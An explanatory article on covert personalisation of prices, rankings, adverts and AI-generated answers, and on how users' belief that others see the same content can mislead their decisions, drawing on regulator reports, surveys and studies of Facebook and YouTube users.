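# Covert personalisation and users' false beliefs about what others see

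## What covert personalisation is

Personalisation means choosing or altering what a person sees on the basis of data about that person. It is covert when the company doing it neither discloses it in a way the person would notice nor makes it evident on the screen. Suppose two neighbours look up the same carton of milk on the same grocer's website at the same moment. The grocer has data suggesting that one household includes several children, and it quotes that household a higher price. Each neighbour sees a single price, with no sign that there is another, and assumes that the other saw the same. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, gives the higher milk price as one of several hypothetical cases in its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026).

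Such cases raise three questions that are easy to confuse: whether content differs between people, whether people know that it does, and whether not knowing changes what they choose. Researchers can show that two customers saw different prices without showing that either was mistaken about it, and they can find widespread ignorance of such differences without showing that it changed any purchase. For prices, even the first question is still open. The FTC wrote in August 2026 that the extent of personalised pricing is not well understood. *FTC probes whether major US companies charge customers different prices* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that in October the agency ordered nine companies, including Delta, Uber and Walmart, to reveal whether they use personal data to set prices.

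### Four forms

Personalised ranking means showing different people different items, or the same items in a different order. When someone searches an online shop for running shoes, the shop may take account of their location, earlier searches and past purchases as well as the words they typed. Search engines, video services, social media feeds and some news sites work in a similar way. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), a legal thesis that draws on sources from the early 2010s, puts the number of versions of Yahoo's news page at more than thirteen million a day. Order matters because people tend to pick items near the top of a list, whatever their price or quality, a tendency discussed in *Algorithms* (2021), a paper by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

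Personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, means using data about a person to set the price they pay. The seller usually wants to base the price on the buyer's willingness to pay, the most that buyer would spend. *Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era* (Gonzaga, 2018), a background note for the OECD, includes this aim in its definition. A seller can personalise prices without changing the listed price by giving vouchers to selected customers, since everyone without one then pays more than those who have one. A seller with little data may sort buyers into a few groups instead of setting a price for each person. A shop can get a similar result by ranking more expensive products higher for shoppers who seem likely to pay more. Gonzaga calls this price steering, and it is not personalised pricing because each product still costs everyone the same.

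Targeted advertising fits adverts to the viewer's apparent interests and habits. In microtargeting, its most intensive form, the sender gives each person or small group the message it expects to persuade them best. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the example of Cambridge Analytica, a political firm that claimed in 2016 to use social media data and online quizzes to build adverts around voters' personality traits. Advertisers also choose whom to leave out, and a job seeker who never receives the adverts for nearby jobs can't tell from their screen that they are missing.

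The newest form is generated text. An AI assistant that stores facts about a user, such as their occupation or the content of past conversations, can use them in its answers, so two people who type the same question may get different advice. A generated answer has no standard version to compare it with, whereas a product page has a common template that might make a difference noticeable. The wording of generated answers is also partly random, so one person who asks twice may get two different answers. A difference between two people's answers therefore does not by itself reveal personalisation.

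### Where the data come from

Gonzaga sorts the data into three kinds. People volunteer some of it, such as a date of birth, a delivery address or answers to a survey. Companies observe more, including people's device, location, past purchases and clicking speed. They use both kinds to infer the rest, which can include income, health, political leanings and responsiveness to adverts. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to infer a person's traits, interests or likely behaviour. For example, the US retailer Target estimated "pregnancy scores" for its customers and sent coupons for baby products to those who scored high.

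To set a personal price, a company must also estimate what a buyer would be willing to pay, because it can't look this up. It can see only whether a visitor with certain characteristics bought at a certain price. It uses a statistical model to estimate from many such outcomes how willingness to pay varies with those characteristics, and then sets the price. According to Gonzaga, a seller may charge less than the estimate because the estimate may be too high, which would lose the sale, and because a competitor may offer less.

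Customers have some idea of what a shop knows from volunteered data, but not from observed or inferred data. Gonzaga argues that the shift towards observed and inferred data allows companies to personalise prices without customers' awareness. The shop may not have done the profiling itself. Online retailers often use specialist firms' software or services, according to the European Commission's *Consumer market study on online market segmentation through personalised pricing/offers* (2018), a large study of online shopping in Europe.

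### Personalised prices, dynamic prices and price tests

Two people can see different prices for reasons that have nothing to do with who they are. Dynamic pricing changes a price over time with supply and demand, so a ride home costs more for everyone when it starts to rain. A price test shows different prices to randomly chosen groups to learn how buyers respond, without using personal data to set the price. For example, a shop might offer the same kettle at £30 to half its visitors and at £33 to the other half. In personalised pricing, the price depends on the buyer. In another of the FTC's hypothetical cases, a hotel charges one guest more because its data suggest that the guest is travelling to a funeral.

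Personalised pricing and random price testing can look identical to a customer. In 2000, an Amazon customer found that deleting cookies, the small files a website uses to recognise a returning browser, lowered the price of DVDs. Amazon appeared to be charging regular customers more, but the company said it had been running a random price test and refunded everyone who had overpaid.

A better documented case concerns Instacart, a US grocery delivery platform. For Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), researchers from that think tank, Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union asked volunteers to fill identical baskets from the same store at the same time and send in screenshots. Of 437 participants, 193 supplied usable records. About three quarters of the items had more than one price. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington, D.C., had five,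 from $3.99 to $4.79. Instacart said that it assigned customers to prices at random and used no personal data in the experiments. The researchers found no statistically meaningful differences by age, race, gender, income or past use of the platform. Their sample was small and unrepresentative, so they could have missed a weak link to some trait, but on this evidence Instacart was running a price test rather than personalising prices. Instacart also said that brands advertising on the platform may use behavioural data to inform discounts, so a random test and a personalised offer could appear on the same page. Fortune (2025) reported that Instacart ended the tests that December.

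Assigning prices at random did not make the differences any more visible to shoppers. Instacart assured retailers in its sales material that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment". A shopper who assumed everyone saw the same egg price was wrong, even though nobody had used data about her to set hers.

### Two gaps in knowledge

Her assumption is an instance of the uniformity belief, the belief that others see what one sees oneself. It may be true or false. It is narrower than the belief that prices never vary, since most people know that air fares change and that petrol costs more in some towns. According to the FTC, shoppers expect that any other consumer, at the same place and time, would see the same price. When the FTC announced its draft, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that people expect the "same price that everyone else sees". This is a regulator's judgement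 of what shoppers reasonably expect, and surveys are needed to establish how many of them actually expect it.

The belief was well founded in print. In *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that readers of a printed newspaper can be certain that other readers see the same adverts, while readers of the same paper's website cannot. They call the online condition, in which nobody knows what anybody else is seeing, epistemic fragmentation. Their argument is about what people can know and leaves open what they believe. One reader may assume that everyone sees the same adverts online, as in print, another may suspect that all of them are tailored, and a third may never have thought about it.

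People can be mistaken about personalisation in two ways. Some do not know that a company selected the item for them. Others know that shops and platforms personalise, but when they see a particular pair of shoes at a particular price, they still assume that a friend would see the same. They either fail to apply what they know or have no way to apply it, because nothing marks the price as tailored.

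A survey can measure whether people have heard of personalised pricing, but to find out whether they recognise it, researchers have to show them an actual instance. The European Commission did this in a simulated shop, and fewer than half of the participants correctly recognised the personalisation. It concluded that people who report being aware of the practice cannot necessarily spot it. The two problems probably need different remedies. General education might make more people aware of the practice, but helping them recognise it seems to call for a notice at the moment of choice.

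People also make the opposite mistake. A traveller who sees a fare rise overnight may conclude that the airline has recognised them, when other passengers have bought the cheap seats. The traveller has wrongly given up the uniformity belief, since everyone is being shown the same higher fare.

### What makes personalisation covert

A disclosure is a notice telling the person that something is personalised and, in fuller forms, how and from which data. Personalisation can be obvious without one, as when an insurer asks for a driver's age and accident record before quoting a premium. The harder cases are those where a notice exists but doesn't make the personalisation obvious.

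Susser and colleagues count an influence as hidden if the person is not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting the decision. If a shop mentions personalised prices deep in its privacy policy, the influence might not count as hidden on this test, because a determined customer could find the passage. But retailers and national experts told the European Commission that people rarely read such statements, so the practice is still covert if the standard is what the customer would notice. The noticing standard is more useful for studying false beliefs, since an unread notice does not change what the customer believes.

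A shop that labels an item "recommended for you" discloses that it picked the item for this customer. If it also set the price using the customer's data and the label doesn't mention this, the recommendation is open but the price is covert. Whether personalisation is covert therefore has to be judged separately for each feature. Similarly, the FTC thinks that describing a price only as "specially selected" would probably mislead, because the description omits the basis of the selection. A customer might take the price for a loyalty reward when the shop has raised it because of data about the customer's disposable income.

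Some practices are known to everyone, but nobody can detect them in a given instance. Online advertising is close to this. Many people know that adverts follow them from site to site, but Milano and colleagues argue that individuals cannot be expected to identify when differential pricing or repeated exposure has affected them, because they cannot see how the platform treats anyone else. An informed person can avoid the false uniformity belief by treating every price and every feed as possibly tailored. But they still cannot tell a tailored price from an ordinary one, so they cannot judge whether it is worth looking elsewhere this time. The practice is therefore still covert, even when it misleads nobody about whether others see the same.

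Individuals can't easily detect covert personalisation, so evidence on how content differs between users comes largely from organised comparisons. In mystery shopping, people pose as ordinary customers and record what they see. In an audit, outsiders systematically test a deployed system, using real users or simulated accounts known as sock puppets.

### Secrecy and harm

Much tailoring helps people. The CMA says that relevant recommendations save time and that targeted discounts can help a new company compete with an established one. Personalised prices can help or harm buyers. Suppose an item costs a seller £5 to supply, and one buyer would pay £16 for it and another £8. If the seller must charge both the same price, it makes £11 by charging £16 and £6 by charging £8, so it charges £16 and the second buyer goes without. If it can charge each buyer a different price, the second gets the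 item for £8 and the first pays no more than before. But if the first buyer would pay only £10, the best single price is £8, and both buy. Separate prices then raise the first buyer's price to £10, and only the seller gains.

Some uses are much harder to defend. The FTC's hypothetical cases include a ride to a medical facility that costs more because the passenger seems to have a life-threatening condition, and a security camera that costs more because court filings identify the customer as a recent victim of crime.

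Whether personalisation is covert is a separate question from whether it harms people. A hidden discount still leaves its recipient better off, while a company that openly charged a gravely ill passenger more would still be exploiting the illness. The FTC has declined for now to say whether fully disclosed personalised prices can be unfair. Susser and colleagues reserve the word "manipulation" for covert influence that is intentional and exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making, which would exclude a search engine that quietly lists nearby restaurants first. They accept that even manipulation may sometimes do enough good to justify the harm. Awareness can also do harm, because people who think someone is watching them may avoid lawful searches, speech or purchases. Researchers call this a chilling effect.

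Secrecy does take away the buyer's chance to respond. If the buyer who paid £10 had known that the seller was quoting someone else £8, they could have tried a private browser window, gone to a shop with fixed prices, or declined to buy. The FTC lists all three responses, and because of them it considers hiding a personalised price likely to matter to the customer's decision.

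## How a mistaken belief about what others see could change a decision

The mistaken belief that everyone sees the same thing changes a person's decision only if they rely on it to work something out, such as whether a lower price exists, whether a product is good, what other people think, or whether anything has gone wrong. The worked examples that follow use invented numbers.

### Searching for a lower price

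Suppose a shopper sees a suitcase at £110. She could check the same page in a private browser window or ask a friend to do it, and she puts the time and trouble at £2. If she thinks everyone sees £110, she has no reason to check. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that checking will reveal a price of £100, she expects to save £5, or £3 after subtracting the £2. In this example, checking is worthwhile whenever she puts the chance of the lower price above 20%. Finding a higher price wouldn't change what she pays, because she could still buy at £110.

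Economists use the same rule in general form. In *Consumer Search with Chain Stores* (2012), a theoretical paper, buyers keep looking only if they expect the next price to beat the best one so far by at least the cost of the search. Jindal and Aribarg (2021), in *The Importance of Price Beliefs in Consumer Search*, studied a nationally representative panel and found that people's price expectations differed widely before they searched. They also found that people revised those expectations too little when they saw new prices. A shopper who once catches a shop quoting two prices might therefore keep assuming that other shops have only one.

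A shopper who believes that this shop quotes everyone £110 may still expect a rival to charge less. Her belief keeps her away from the rival only if she also thinks £110 is roughly the going rate. She could easily assume this if she sees the price as a fact about the market rather than as "the retailer's estimate of how much they are willing to pay". The FTC's chairman drew this contrast in a statement quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

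In Fishman's *Search with learning and price adjustment dynamics* (1996), buyers who see a price go up cannot tell at first whether costs have risen for every seller or only for this one. If only this seller's costs have risen, buyers who suspect a general increase search too little, and the seller's price goes up by more than it should. A shopper who mistakes a price aimed at her for a general one would be in a similar position, although Fishman's model is about costs, not personal data. In Benabou and Gertner's *Search with Learning from Prices* (1993), by contrast, uncertainty about costs makes each price harder to interpret, and buyers may respond by searching more, which strengthens competition.

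Correcting the belief could also reduce search, which is a more serious difficulty. *Pigou Meets Wolinsky* (Groh and von Wangenheim, 2024) models two sellers with different products, each of which can see exactly how much a visitor would pay for its own product. A buyer visits one seller free and must pay to visit the other. Buyers who understand the system expect either seller to charge the full amount they would pay, so they have nothing to gain from a second visit and even a tiny cost deters them. Since nobody shops around, both sellers can charge that amount. Buyers who think that prices don't depend on their own tastes search more. This forces the sellers to compete, and these buyers end up better off than under uniform prices unless searching is very expensive.

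Another illustrative case shows why unaware buyers search more. A shopper is equally likely to value a coat in the second shop at £60 or £100, and the shop will charge her exactly that amount. If she knows this, she expects to gain nothing from going. If she thinks instead that the shop charges £60 or £100 at random, she sees a one-in-four chance of finding a coat she values at £100 on sale for £60. She would gain £40 from that purchase, so she would spend up to £10 to go and look. She will be disappointed if the shop does charge her full valuation, but once many shoppers visit both shops, competition prevents either shop from doing so.

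In a version of the model with both aware and unaware buyers, Groh and von Wangenheim find that increasing the share of aware buyers makes everyone worse off. Their result differs from the suitcase example because the suitcase buyer could search for a price set without her data, whereas the coat buyer could find only another price fitted to her. Accordingly, a right to shop anonymously helps all buyers in the model if some of them use it. The model's unaware buyers know that prices vary but not that the prices they see are linked to their own tastes, so the result may not hold in the same form for people who think a shop charges everyone the same price.

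Some evidence from a real market suggests that tailored prices discourage buyers from searching. Marshall (2019), in *Search and Wholesale Price Discrimination*, studied a wholesale market in which some customers paid up to 70% more than others. Marshall estimated that tailored prices raised sellers' profits by up to 52%, partly because buyers had less to gain from searching. The model assumes that buyers understand how the market works, so mistaken beliefs play no part in this effect.

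The belief that everyone sees the same price costs a shopper money only if she could easily find a lower price and the belief stops her from looking. Someone who always uses a comparison site would find the cheaper offer whatever she believed. Competition can also make the belief harmless. The European Union argued in its 2018 note to the OECD on personalised pricing that a seller cannot sustain a high personal price if buyers can easily find the same product for less elsewhere, though it added that unawareness and inertia may increase a seller's market power.

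When a shop charges everyone the same price, it has to keep that price low to retain customers who compare prices, which also protects those who don't. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, warns that personalised pricing can remove this protection, since the shop can charge passive customers more. The European consumer organisation BEUC suggested in 2018 that better-off shoppers might also be better informed and so avoid high personal prices, leaving poorer shoppers to pay them.

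General suspicion would also lead a shopper to check, whatever the page looked like. But people may be suspicious of the wrong things. In the experiment *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy* (2023), participants seemed not to realise that their film ratings could affect the price of a lottery ticket.

### Judging quality from a ranking

A shopper may treat a product's position in a list as evidence that it is good. Suppose she is looking at headphones on a site where 60% of good products and 20% of bad ones reach the top of a list, and she thinks the headphones are equally likely to be good or bad. Out of 100 such products, 30 of the 50 good ones and 10 of the 50 bad ones would reach the top. Thirty of those 40 are good, so a top position should raise her estimate of the chance that the headphones are good from 50% to 75%. But if the site put them first only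 because she had clicked on that brand before, their position is not evidence of quality, and her estimate should stay at 50%.

This could change whether she buys. Suppose a good pair would be worth £10 more to her than it costs, and a bad pair £15 less. If she thinks the chance of a good pair is 75%, she expects to gain £3.75 by buying. If she thinks it is 50%, she expects to lose £2.50. She should buy only if she thinks the chance is above 60%.

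Many rankings probably combine public and personal information. Suppose the site in the illustration ranks by quality in a fraction *w* of searches and only by her past clicks in the rest, and that ranking by clicks puts 40% of good products and 40% of bad products at the top. The correct estimate of the chance that a top-ranked product is good is then 0.5 + 0.25*w*. If the site ranks half of searches by quality, this chance is 62.5%, and buying is still the right decision even though she overestimates it. Her mistake leads to a bad purchase only if *w* is below 0.4.

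Learning from other people's choices is reasonable when everyone can see the same record of them. *Herding Prices* (2025) models buyers who each see what earlier buyers chose, receive a private hint about which of two products is better, and can pay to check the other seller. Even in this model, a fad for the worse product sometimes persists. A shopper who ignores a popularity ranking because she suspects it is personalised may therefore be giving up less than she thinks.

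The top position can also mean different things on the same site. The EU's note cites research suggesting that the accommodation platform Airbnb lists the best-behaved hosts first, and other research suggesting that it steers guests towards hosts who are likely to accept them. A guest who takes the top position as a sign of good behaviour could be wrong if it instead reflects the likelihood of acceptance. The host is worth contacting in either case, since a guest gains little from applying to someone who will refuse.

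The mistake matters most when the ranking is largely personal and the shopper lacks better evidence, such as independent reviews or a free trial. It makes no difference if she clicks on the first item simply because it is first, which the CMA's work suggests is common. The ranking may also suit her so well that the mistake doesn't change what she buys. For example, if her past clicks show that she likes light headphones with soft pads, the pair the site puts first may be the one she would have chosen after an hour of comparing.

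### Judging what other people think

Readers of a social media feed can mistake comments chosen to suit them for a representative sample of public opinion. Suppose 40% of a town's residents favour a new bypass and post 400 comments for it, while the other 60% post 600 against it. The feed shows one supporter 240 of the favourable comments and 60 of the opposing ones, so 80% of the comments she sees support the bypass. If she takes this as the town's view, she may skip a public meeting that she would have attended had she known her side was in the minority.

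Her belief that everyone sees the same comments would not by itself justify her conclusion, because people who post comments may be unlike those who don't, and everyone could be seeing the same unrepresentative selection. But the belief does stop her from suspecting that the selection depends on her. If she knew only that the feed favoured comments like her own, she would know that 80% was too high but not by how much. If she also knew that it was six times as likely to show her any given favourable comment as any given hostile one, she could work out the true figure, 40%.

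Some decisions depend on what other people have seen as well as what they think. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe discusses coordination problems, in which each person wants to take part only if others do. A protest is an example, since a large crowd makes arrests less likely. For a message to bring people out, each potential protester must receive it, know that the others received it, know that the others know this, and so on. A fact that everyone knows in this way is called common knowledge.

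In Chwe's example, two colleagues are separated on a crowded bus when an acquaintance on the pavement shouts an invitation to both to get off for a drink. Each wants to go only if the other does. Both may hear the shout and still stay, because neither can tell whether the other heard. Even if one sees the other look up, she may stay because she doubts he knows that she heard. People rarely reason consciously through many such layers, and often don't need to. If the two had caught each other's eye as the acquaintance shouted, both would have got off.

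An advert that everyone knows is public can persuade people in a way that a private one cannot. Suppose a messaging app is worth £10 to someone if her friend joins and nothing otherwise, and setting it up takes effort she values at £4. She sees an advert for it during a televised final, assumes her friend saw it too, and thinks there is a 70% chance that he will join. She therefore expects to gain £3 by joining. If she knew that the company had sent the advert to her alone, she might put the chance at 20% and expect to lose £2. Mistaking a targeted advert for a general one would therefore lead her to join, and she would probably find that her friend wasn't there. Conversely, if the company advertised to both of them and each thought the advert was private, neither might join, although both would have gained by doing so.

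Chwe found that advertisers seem to value this kind of publicity. Between 1989 and 2000, the Super Bowl, the American football final, carried 86 commercials for beer, 71 for soft drinks and 70 for cars, but only two for batteries. People often drink beer with others and may prefer a brand that their guests know, while few care which batteries their friends buy. Chwe also compared 119 brands on three American television networks in 1988 and 1989. Brands whose appeal plausibly depended on other buyers paid an average of $10.20 per thousand households reached, against $5.40 for the rest, and advertised on more popular programmes. This is weak support for the theory, because 13 of the 18 brands in the first group were beers, and brewers may have had other reasons to pay more for these audiences.

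Advertisers can also create false beliefs about what others have seen. Chwe retells a story from the memoirs of Harry Reichenbach, an early American theatre publicist. A rival theatre was about to open with two plays, so Reichenbach placed a newspaper advert saying his client would not revive them because half the town already knew them by heart. Nobody in the town had seen either play, but according to Chwe the advert made everyone think that everyone else had.

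None of this matters for products that are equally useful whether or not anyone else buys them. When other people's choices do matter, a buyer can easily ask them, and published polls and audience figures help when there are too many people to ask. Chwe argues that advertising has the greatest advantage on subjects that friends avoid, such as bad breath, which the makers of Listerine mouthwash exploited in the 1920s. Assuming that every message is private is a poor remedy, because it leads people to discount even the messages that everybody did see.

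### Noticing errors and unfair treatment

People who assume that everyone gets the same treatment have little reason to compare theirs with anyone else's. Suppose faulty software overcharges 200 of a shop's 10,000 customers. If 5% of the 200, or ten people, compare their price with another customer's, nearly all of them will discover the discrepancy, because most customers paid the right price. If one in five of them complains, the shop gets about two complaints, which may be enough to expose the fault. If only 0.1% of the overcharged customers compare prices, the chance of even one complaint is about 4%.

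Such a complaint mostly benefits the other 199 people, so even customers who know that prices can differ may check less than would be good for customers as a whole. In its 2018 note to the OECD, the United Kingdom made the related point that buyers who don't know that others see different prices find it harder to tell what a normal price is, and so put less pressure on sellers to keep prices down.

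People who complain about an advert are often not the people it puts at risk. Milano and colleagues describe a teacher who reports an advert that exploits teenagers' worries about their bodies, and a financial adviser who recognises a fraudulent tax scheme. With targeted advertising, the teacher and the adviser may never see these adverts. If the teacher stopped assuming that everyone sees the same adverts, she would have a reason to ask what her pupils see, but she would still need a way to look at it.

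*Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* argues that isolation can also make it harder for people to understand what has happened to them. For example, someone with an unusually high insurance quote might blame the market or her own circumstances if she never meets anyone in the same position.

A few people who check what others see may be enough to protect everyone else, in which case this mechanism matters only when almost nobody checks. *Personalised Pricing and Disclosure*, a review for the UK government by Ennis and Lam (2020), recounts how a single customer exposed Amazon's DVD price test and the public backlash led the company's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, to call it a mistake. The review adds that smaller and more specialised sellers may depend less on their reputation and so be less restrained by the risk of exposure.

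Competition helps only if customers who leave a shop know what they will get elsewhere, and comparing shops will not reveal how one shop treats different people. General suspicion encourages people to compare what they are offered, though some of the differences they report will be ordinary dynamic pricing. Personalisation that matches people's tastes can also make them less likely to object. Milano and colleagues observe that people who like gambling adverts are unlikely to complain about receiving them, even if targeting those people is unethical.

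### The ideal experiment

To test whether the uniformity belief changes decisions, researchers would have to hold the content fixed and vary only what people believe others see. Comparing a tailored page with an ordinary one cannot isolate the belief's effect, because the content differs too.

Researchers could run a shop in which participants spend real money. They would use each participant's data to work out which page a personalised shop would show, and keep only those who would get a particular page, with the suitcase at £110. They would then randomly assign some of these people to a group in which everyone sees that page, and the rest to a group in which other members see different pages. They would tell each person which kind of group they were in. All the participants under study would see the same page and hear the truth, so any difference in their behaviour would come from what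 the researchers told them. A third set of participants would see the page without any message, to show how people behave on their own assumptions.

The researchers would record whether participants paid to check for a lower price, how good they thought the top-ranked product was, and what they bought. If the researchers used a page of comments instead of a shop, they could ask participants to estimate public opinion and offer them a joint activity that is worthwhile only if enough others join. They could also plant a pricing error and count how many people compared what they saw and reported it. In each case, they would need to ask participants afterwards what they thought others had seen, to check that they had noticed and believed the message.

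The message would need careful wording, because telling people that others see different pages based on personal data also reveals that the shop is profiling them, and they may leave out of anger or concern for their privacy. Researchers could tell another group that the pages differ at random. If only the message about personal data changed behaviour, people would more likely be reacting to the profiling than to the difference itself. Showing participants the prices that others received would reveal too much, because they would learn of the lower price as well as having their belief corrected.

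A study of a radio soap opera comes close to this design because the programme stayed the same while listeners' knowledge of the audience changed. Chwe recounts in *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge* that the programme had an effect when villagers heard it over a loudspeaker or at community meetings, and seemed to work only when each listener knew that others were hearing it. But people who hear a programme together can also watch each other's reactions and talk about it afterwards, so the setting may have contributed to the effect.

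Even a clear experimental result would not show how often the mistake matters in everyday life, which also depends on how often content differs between users and how many people assume that it doesn't. Suppose one purchase in ten is made at a price raised for that buyer, 60% of those buyers assume everyone sees the same price, and correcting that belief would lead a quarter of them to find a cheaper offer. The mistake would then cost buyers money in 1.5% of purchases.

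## What surveys show people know and assume

The 60% in that example is invented, and the obvious way to get a real figure is a survey. But pollsters have mostly asked related questions, such as whether people have heard of personalisation, how common they think it is and whether they approve of it. The results give some idea of who might hold the uniformity belief, but not of how many people do.

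The European Commission's 2018 market study combined a consumer survey with mystery shopping and an online experiment. The survey covered 23,050 people in Norway, Iceland and the 28 countries then in the EU. The answers below are from the EU respondents.

| Practice | Reported at least some understanding of it | Thought most or nearly all websites used it |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted advertising | 67% | 71% |
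| Personalised ranking | 62% | 53% |
| Personalised pricing | 44% | 28% |

People knew least about personalised pricing, probably because it is harder to notice than an advert for a product they recently looked at. In the survey, 28% thought that most websites personalised prices. Some of the other 72% may have thought that a minority of websites did, or had no view, so the figure doesn't show how many believed that everyone sees the same price.

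Respondents who were older, had little education or struggled to make ends meet reported less awareness of personalisation in general. This fits BEUC's suggestion that better-off shoppers might be better informed. Twelve per cent of respondents reported a bad experience with personalised pricing, though few of them can have been sure that the price was personalised.

### Knowing the law and wanting one price

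*Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 2,014 adult internet users in the United States from the late summer of 2022. Of those surveyed, 63% did not know that an online shop may legally charge different prices depending on where the customer is. This includes 38% of the whole sample who said they didn't know, which leaves 25% who gave the wrong answer.

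A person who thinks such prices are illegal may well assume that everyone pays the same, but she could also assume that shops break the law. Someone who knows they are legal may still think that hardly any shops charge them. The question was also about location, and two neighbours who both know that prices vary by region could still expect to see the same price as each other.

In its draft policy on personalised pricing, the FTC cites the university's summary of this survey and a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 67% of Americans said they understood little or nothing about what companies do with their data. Both support the FTC's point that many people don't understand how companies collect and use data about them, but they don't establish its further claim that shoppers expect everyone else to see the same price. The FTC bases that claim on the long custom of charging one price in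 most shops, which makes it plausible but doesn't show how many shoppers have this expectation.

More recent research comes largely from campaigners, who are more interested in what the public wants than in what it assumes. The American Economic Liberties Project (2026), a group that opposes surveillance pricing, held focus groups on it. Many participants at first confused personalised pricing with inflation, and talked about the cost of groceries and housing. Once they understood the difference, most objected to prices based on who the buyer is but not to prices based on market conditions. A poll about "surveillance pricing" that doesn't explain the term may therefore measure anger about high prices in general.

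The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Unveils New Focus Group Research* reports that participants "expect transparent, uniform pricing". This could mean that they predict uniform prices or that they demand them. The phrase appears under the slogan "the price should be the price", which suggests a demand. Groundwork Collaborative's *Strong Majority of Americans Want Corporations to End Deceptive Surveillance Pricing Schemes* (2026) is similarly ambiguous. It reports that 80% of voters said an item should cost all customers the same, but voters could say this because they think uniform pricing is normal or because they suspect it no longer happens.

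Talker Research surveyed 2,000 Americans in December 2025 and found that 62% were concerned about retailers using data to personalise prices. This concern may be evidence against the belief that everyone pays the same price, because someone who already worries about personalised prices has at least considered that others might be paying less. But a respondent who first heard of the practice from the pollster could also report concern, and may have assumed until then that everyone paid the same.

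### What Facebook users thought they were seeing

Researchers have studied beliefs about social media feeds in more depth, though much of this work is now old. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. Before asking about algorithms, they asked each participant to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted something for all her friends to see, and to say whether the post would appear in the participant's own feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook selected what they saw. They were certain Sarah's post would appear, and thought that if they missed it, they must have scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

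The researchers then showed participants everything their friends had posted during a recent period of up to a week, next to what Facebook had shown in their feeds. Seven people who had not known that Facebook selected posts discovered that friends they had thought were silent were posting regularly. One had assumed that a friend with family problems had closed her account. Others had concluded that a friend was deliberately hiding posts from them, and one had taken this as a sign that the two of them weren't close. These participants had drawn false conclusions about their relationships because they attributed Facebook's choices to their friends.

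Most of the 15 who already knew had worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that they saw far more from some friends than from others, and seven reasoned that there was too much material for Facebook to show it all. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew, and they had access to statistics on how many people each post had reached. People who had been members for longer or had more friends were no more likely to know. People apparently learned little from years of looking at a feed unless they had something to compare it with, and a shopper who sees a single price has even less to compare.

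Two to six months later, 30 of the participants answered follow-up questions, and 83% said they had changed how they used Facebook. Some had switched to showing the most recent posts first, and others had become choosier about what they "liked". Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, while one had left Facebook because she felt it had lied to her. The study had no comparison group, and people who had spent up to three hours discussing their feed might have changed their habits anyway.

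The mistake Eslami and colleagues found was a belief that the feed was complete, which differs from the uniformity belief. Two people with different friends would have different feeds even if Facebook hid nothing, and the participants presumably knew this. The two beliefs coincide for any single post, because if Facebook hid nothing, the post would reach all of its author's friends. Knowing that Facebook selects posts doesn't guarantee a correct view of what others see. One participant who knew about the selection thought a post needed a certain number of likes or comments before Facebook would show it. Under that rule, a popular post could reach all of its author's friends.

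In 2015, Rader and Gray asked a larger group of Facebook users whether their feeds showed every post their friends made, and let them answer in their own words. They sorted the answers into six kinds of belief, according to *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues, 2020). Some people thought there was no selection, some speculated about an algorithm, and others thought posts were missing because friends had restricted who could see them. If asked whether everyone sees the same posts, this last group would have correctly said no, but they would have been thinking of their friends' privacy settings rather than anything Facebook did with data about them.

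In 2018 the Pew Research Center found that 53% of American adults on Facebook said they did not understand why some posts appeared in their feed and others didn't. Among users under 30, 59% said they had a good understanding, compared with 38% of those aged 50 and over. In a Gallup and Knight Foundation survey that Nieman Lab (2018) described, 73% thought internet companies should show everyone the same topics regardless of their interests or past browsing. This is a preference, and people who hold it may know that feeds differ.

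Awareness probably depends on how a service presents the content it selects. Alvarado and colleagues interviewed 18 YouTube viewers aged 37 to 60 in Belgium, Costa Rica and Germany. The viewers generally knew that the site recommended videos to them but understood little about how. YouTube shows its suggestions separately from the video the viewer chose, whereas a Facebook user in 2015 could easily mistake the feed for a full list of friends' news. The viewers were also well educated, so they may have known more than most people their age.

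### Errors in both directions

So far the typical mistake has been to overlook personalisation. To find out whether people also see it where there is none, researchers need to compare people's beliefs with what a service does. Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra did this for YouTube in *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023). They asked 99 American users how much they thought the site personalised its search results and its "up next" recommendations. The participants then installed a browser extension that ran 88 searches about the 2020 presidential election over nine days. The extension ran each search in two windows, one signed in to the participant's account and one private, where YouTube would not use the account's history. It also played 45 videos in both windows and recorded the next five recommendations after each.

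Most participants thought that YouTube personalised search results at least somewhat, and 34% thought it did so to a great extent, but the two windows gave nearly the same results. Recommendations differed greatly between the windows, yet only 51.5% of participants thought that YouTube personalised them to a great extent. Participants therefore tended to overestimate how much YouTube personalised search results, and many underestimated how much it personalised recommendations.

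The finding about search is less certain than it looks. Participants gave their opinion of YouTube searches in general, but the audit covered only one subject, on which YouTube had adopted special policies against misinformation. Someone who thinks YouTube tailors searches for recipes or music could be right. Both windows also ran on the same computer, so the comparison would probably have missed any tailoring by location.

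A more familiar overestimate is the belief that phones listen to conversations to choose adverts. Companies deny using microphones this way without consent. In *My phone must be listening!*, Segijn, Strycharz and colleagues (2025) surveyed 886 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Poland in the spring of 2023. They asked how someone might see an advert for a product they had recently talked about. Among American respondents, 72% thought it at least somewhat likely that a device had been listening, compared with 57% in Poland and 56% in the Netherlands.

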